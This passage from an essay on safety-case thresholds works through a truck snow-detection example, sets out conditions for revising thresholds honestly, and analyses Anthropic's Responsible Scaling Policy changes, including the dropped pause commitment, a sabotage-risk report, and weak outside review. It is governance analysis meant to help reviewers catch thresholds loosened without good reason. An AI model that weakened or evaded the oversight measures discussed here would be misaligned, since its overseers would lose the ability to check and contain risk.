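Some thresholds should change, because the people who set them had to guess how the system would be used. Loba and colleagues expect various breaches in the early commercial use of automated vehicles and want a root-cause analysis of each one. Sometimes the developer will need to change the vehicle or the structure of the argument. In other cases, recalibrating an indicator's threshold or the assumptions behind the indicator may be enough.

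Loba and colleagues give the example of the rate at which a truck fails to detect heavy snow. A breach might lead only to a new threshold, but it could also mean that trucks keep driving in weather they can't handle. The developer might then have to narrow the permitted conditions or change the sensors. The paper doesn't give a rule for choosing between these responses, but the tolerable risk provides one.

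Suppose heavy snow may go undetected on at most two trips in 10,000. The developer assumed that heavy snow would occur on 2% of trips, so the trucks may miss it on at most 1% of those trips. In use, they miss it on 1.5%, which breaches the limit.

| Trips with heavy snow | Miss rate allowed | Verdict on 1.5% | Proper response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | Pass | Relax the threshold |
| 2%, as assumed | 1% | Fail | Improve detection or restrict use |
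| 4% | 0.5% | Fail by more than first thought | Tighten the threshold, and improve detection or restrict use |

The new estimate of how often it snows must come from a source other than the trucks' own detectors, such as weather stations along the route. A detector that misses snow makes snow look rarer, which would justify a looser limit for that same detector. One mild winter isn't enough data, because it is a favourable period, like the assistant's best month.

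Four conditions help to keep such a change honest:

- **A dated record.** It should give the old and new values, who approved the change, and which results they had seen. The original failure stays on file.
- **A reason independent of the failed result.** The same reason should justify the change even if the node had passed. Better weather data meets this condition. "The detector can't do any better" doesn't, because it amounts to a request to accept more risk.
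- **Outside review.** The reviewer should gain nothing from a pass and should be able to refuse the change.
- **A retest on fresh data.** If the reason really is independent, the old data still count as evidence. But outsiders can't be sure that the failed score had no influence on the new limit, and a fresh test reduces their dependence on the developer's word.

Until all four are complete, the old threshold should stay in force. The trucks would have to avoid heavy snow by some other means, such as cancelling trips when the forecast is bad.

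Denney and Pai distinguish two kinds of drift, which helps with the second condition. "Operating environment drift" is a change in the world outside the system, such as more snow. "Practical drift" is a change inside the system, such as the runway operators relaxing one safeguard after another. A change in the environment can be a good reason to recalculate a threshold. The right response to practical drift is to restore the safeguard, or to ask whoever approved the original risk to approve a higher one.

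If organisations review thresholds only after failures, they will loosen them more often than they tighten them, even if everyone is honest. This is because failures draw attention to thresholds that are too strict, while nobody looks at those that are too loose because systems pass them. Organisations should therefore also review thresholds on a schedule, including those that every system has passed.

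### Anthropic's changed threshold

In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links capability thresholds to measures against catastrophic risks. Its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows that even small changes can be hard to judge. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Better tests are a good reason for some extra time, but a three-day delay doesn't by itself justify three more months, during which models may improve without a new round of tests.

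In May 2025, the company made what it called a minor revision to its security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under state pressure from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. This widened the gap in protection, and a reviewer who skipped changes labelled "minor" would have missed it.

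The largest change came in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for AI research. But the company added that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk as an additional safeguard. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy:

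| | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Argument required at that threshold | An "affirmative case" from Anthropic that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A "strong argument", as a recommendation to the whole industry |
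| If the required safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No commitment to pause |

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had already used this doubling of progress to define a higher threshold in its old policy. In effect, the company removed the nearer threshold and kept the more distant one.

Anthropic gives competition as the main reason. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very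 costly measures or even a pause.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. However, the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones.

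The new policy also has defenders. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including models it uses only internally. On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it wouldn't keep.

Judged by the four conditions, the change has an excellent dated record. Anyone can read the old versions, and for most updates Anthropic also publishes a copy with the changes marked. The reason for the change is less convincing. The argument about competition doesn't depend on any model's score, but the company acted on it two weeks after describing how difficult it had become to rule out that a model had reached the old threshold. The argument about incentives would justify weakening almost any threshold with a serious consequence. Letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has reached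 the threshold would address the incentive problem without removing the consequence.

Outside review was the weakest part. Williams and Freund point out that under version 3.0, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that an independent reviewer steps in only under narrow conditions. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. That is an improvement, but these reviews do not amount to approval of new thresholds.

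Later events show that the new threshold could be met. The current version treats it as met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

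Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expectations, which a company that wanted only to avoid the threshold would hardly have done. But the declaration now requires less of the company. The policy commits Anthropic to security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, alignment tests, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic completed the work on internal attacks on 6 October, before the declaration. A reviewer should therefore check what an organisation has to do differently after it reaches a threshold, as well as where the threshold lies.

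### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer with little time should ask for the most recent failed node and trace the failure up the tree. This shows whether a system can fail to meet the threshold, whether the failure reached the parent node, and whether anyone acted on it. If no node has ever failed, the reviewer should ask how far each score was above its threshold. In a large tree, even good systems fail some tests by chance, so a perfect record means the systems are far better than required, the thresholds are too loose, or some results are missing.

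A threshold with no link to a tolerable harm is reason enough to reject the claim that the risk is acceptable. Most other gaps are reasons to ask for more evidence before rejecting the claim.

| Ask for | Be concerned if |
|---|---|
| The harm that each threshold permits, and the name of whoever accepted it | The calculation starts from a test score, or the people at risk had no say |
| The total of all the shares of the risk budget | The shares add up to more than the tolerance, or leave nothing for unknown causes |
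| The dates of the threshold, the test and the result | The threshold is newer than the result |
| Every test run, including abandoned ones | Only the successful run is on file |
| The number of cases, how the testers chose them, and the confidence interval | The organisation reports only a percentage |
| Scores on test cases that the developers have never seen | The scores are clearly lower than on the old cases |
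| Evidence that each measure follows the real outcome | The measure shows only that a safeguard is switched on |
| A check of the data source with planted failures | Nobody has tried one, or the source missed many of them |
| The parent's verdict with each child set to zero in turn | The parent passes even though its claim would be false |
| A list of past harms and near misses, matched to nodes | Some of them match no node, or matched only nodes that had passed |
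| All revisions, with their direction and the reason for each | Nearly all of them loosen a limit, or the reasons appear only after failures |
| All current exceptions, with owners and expiry dates | Some have expired but the system still relies on them |
| The name of someone who can stop the release, and the last time they did | Nobody has that power, or the person who has it gains from the release |
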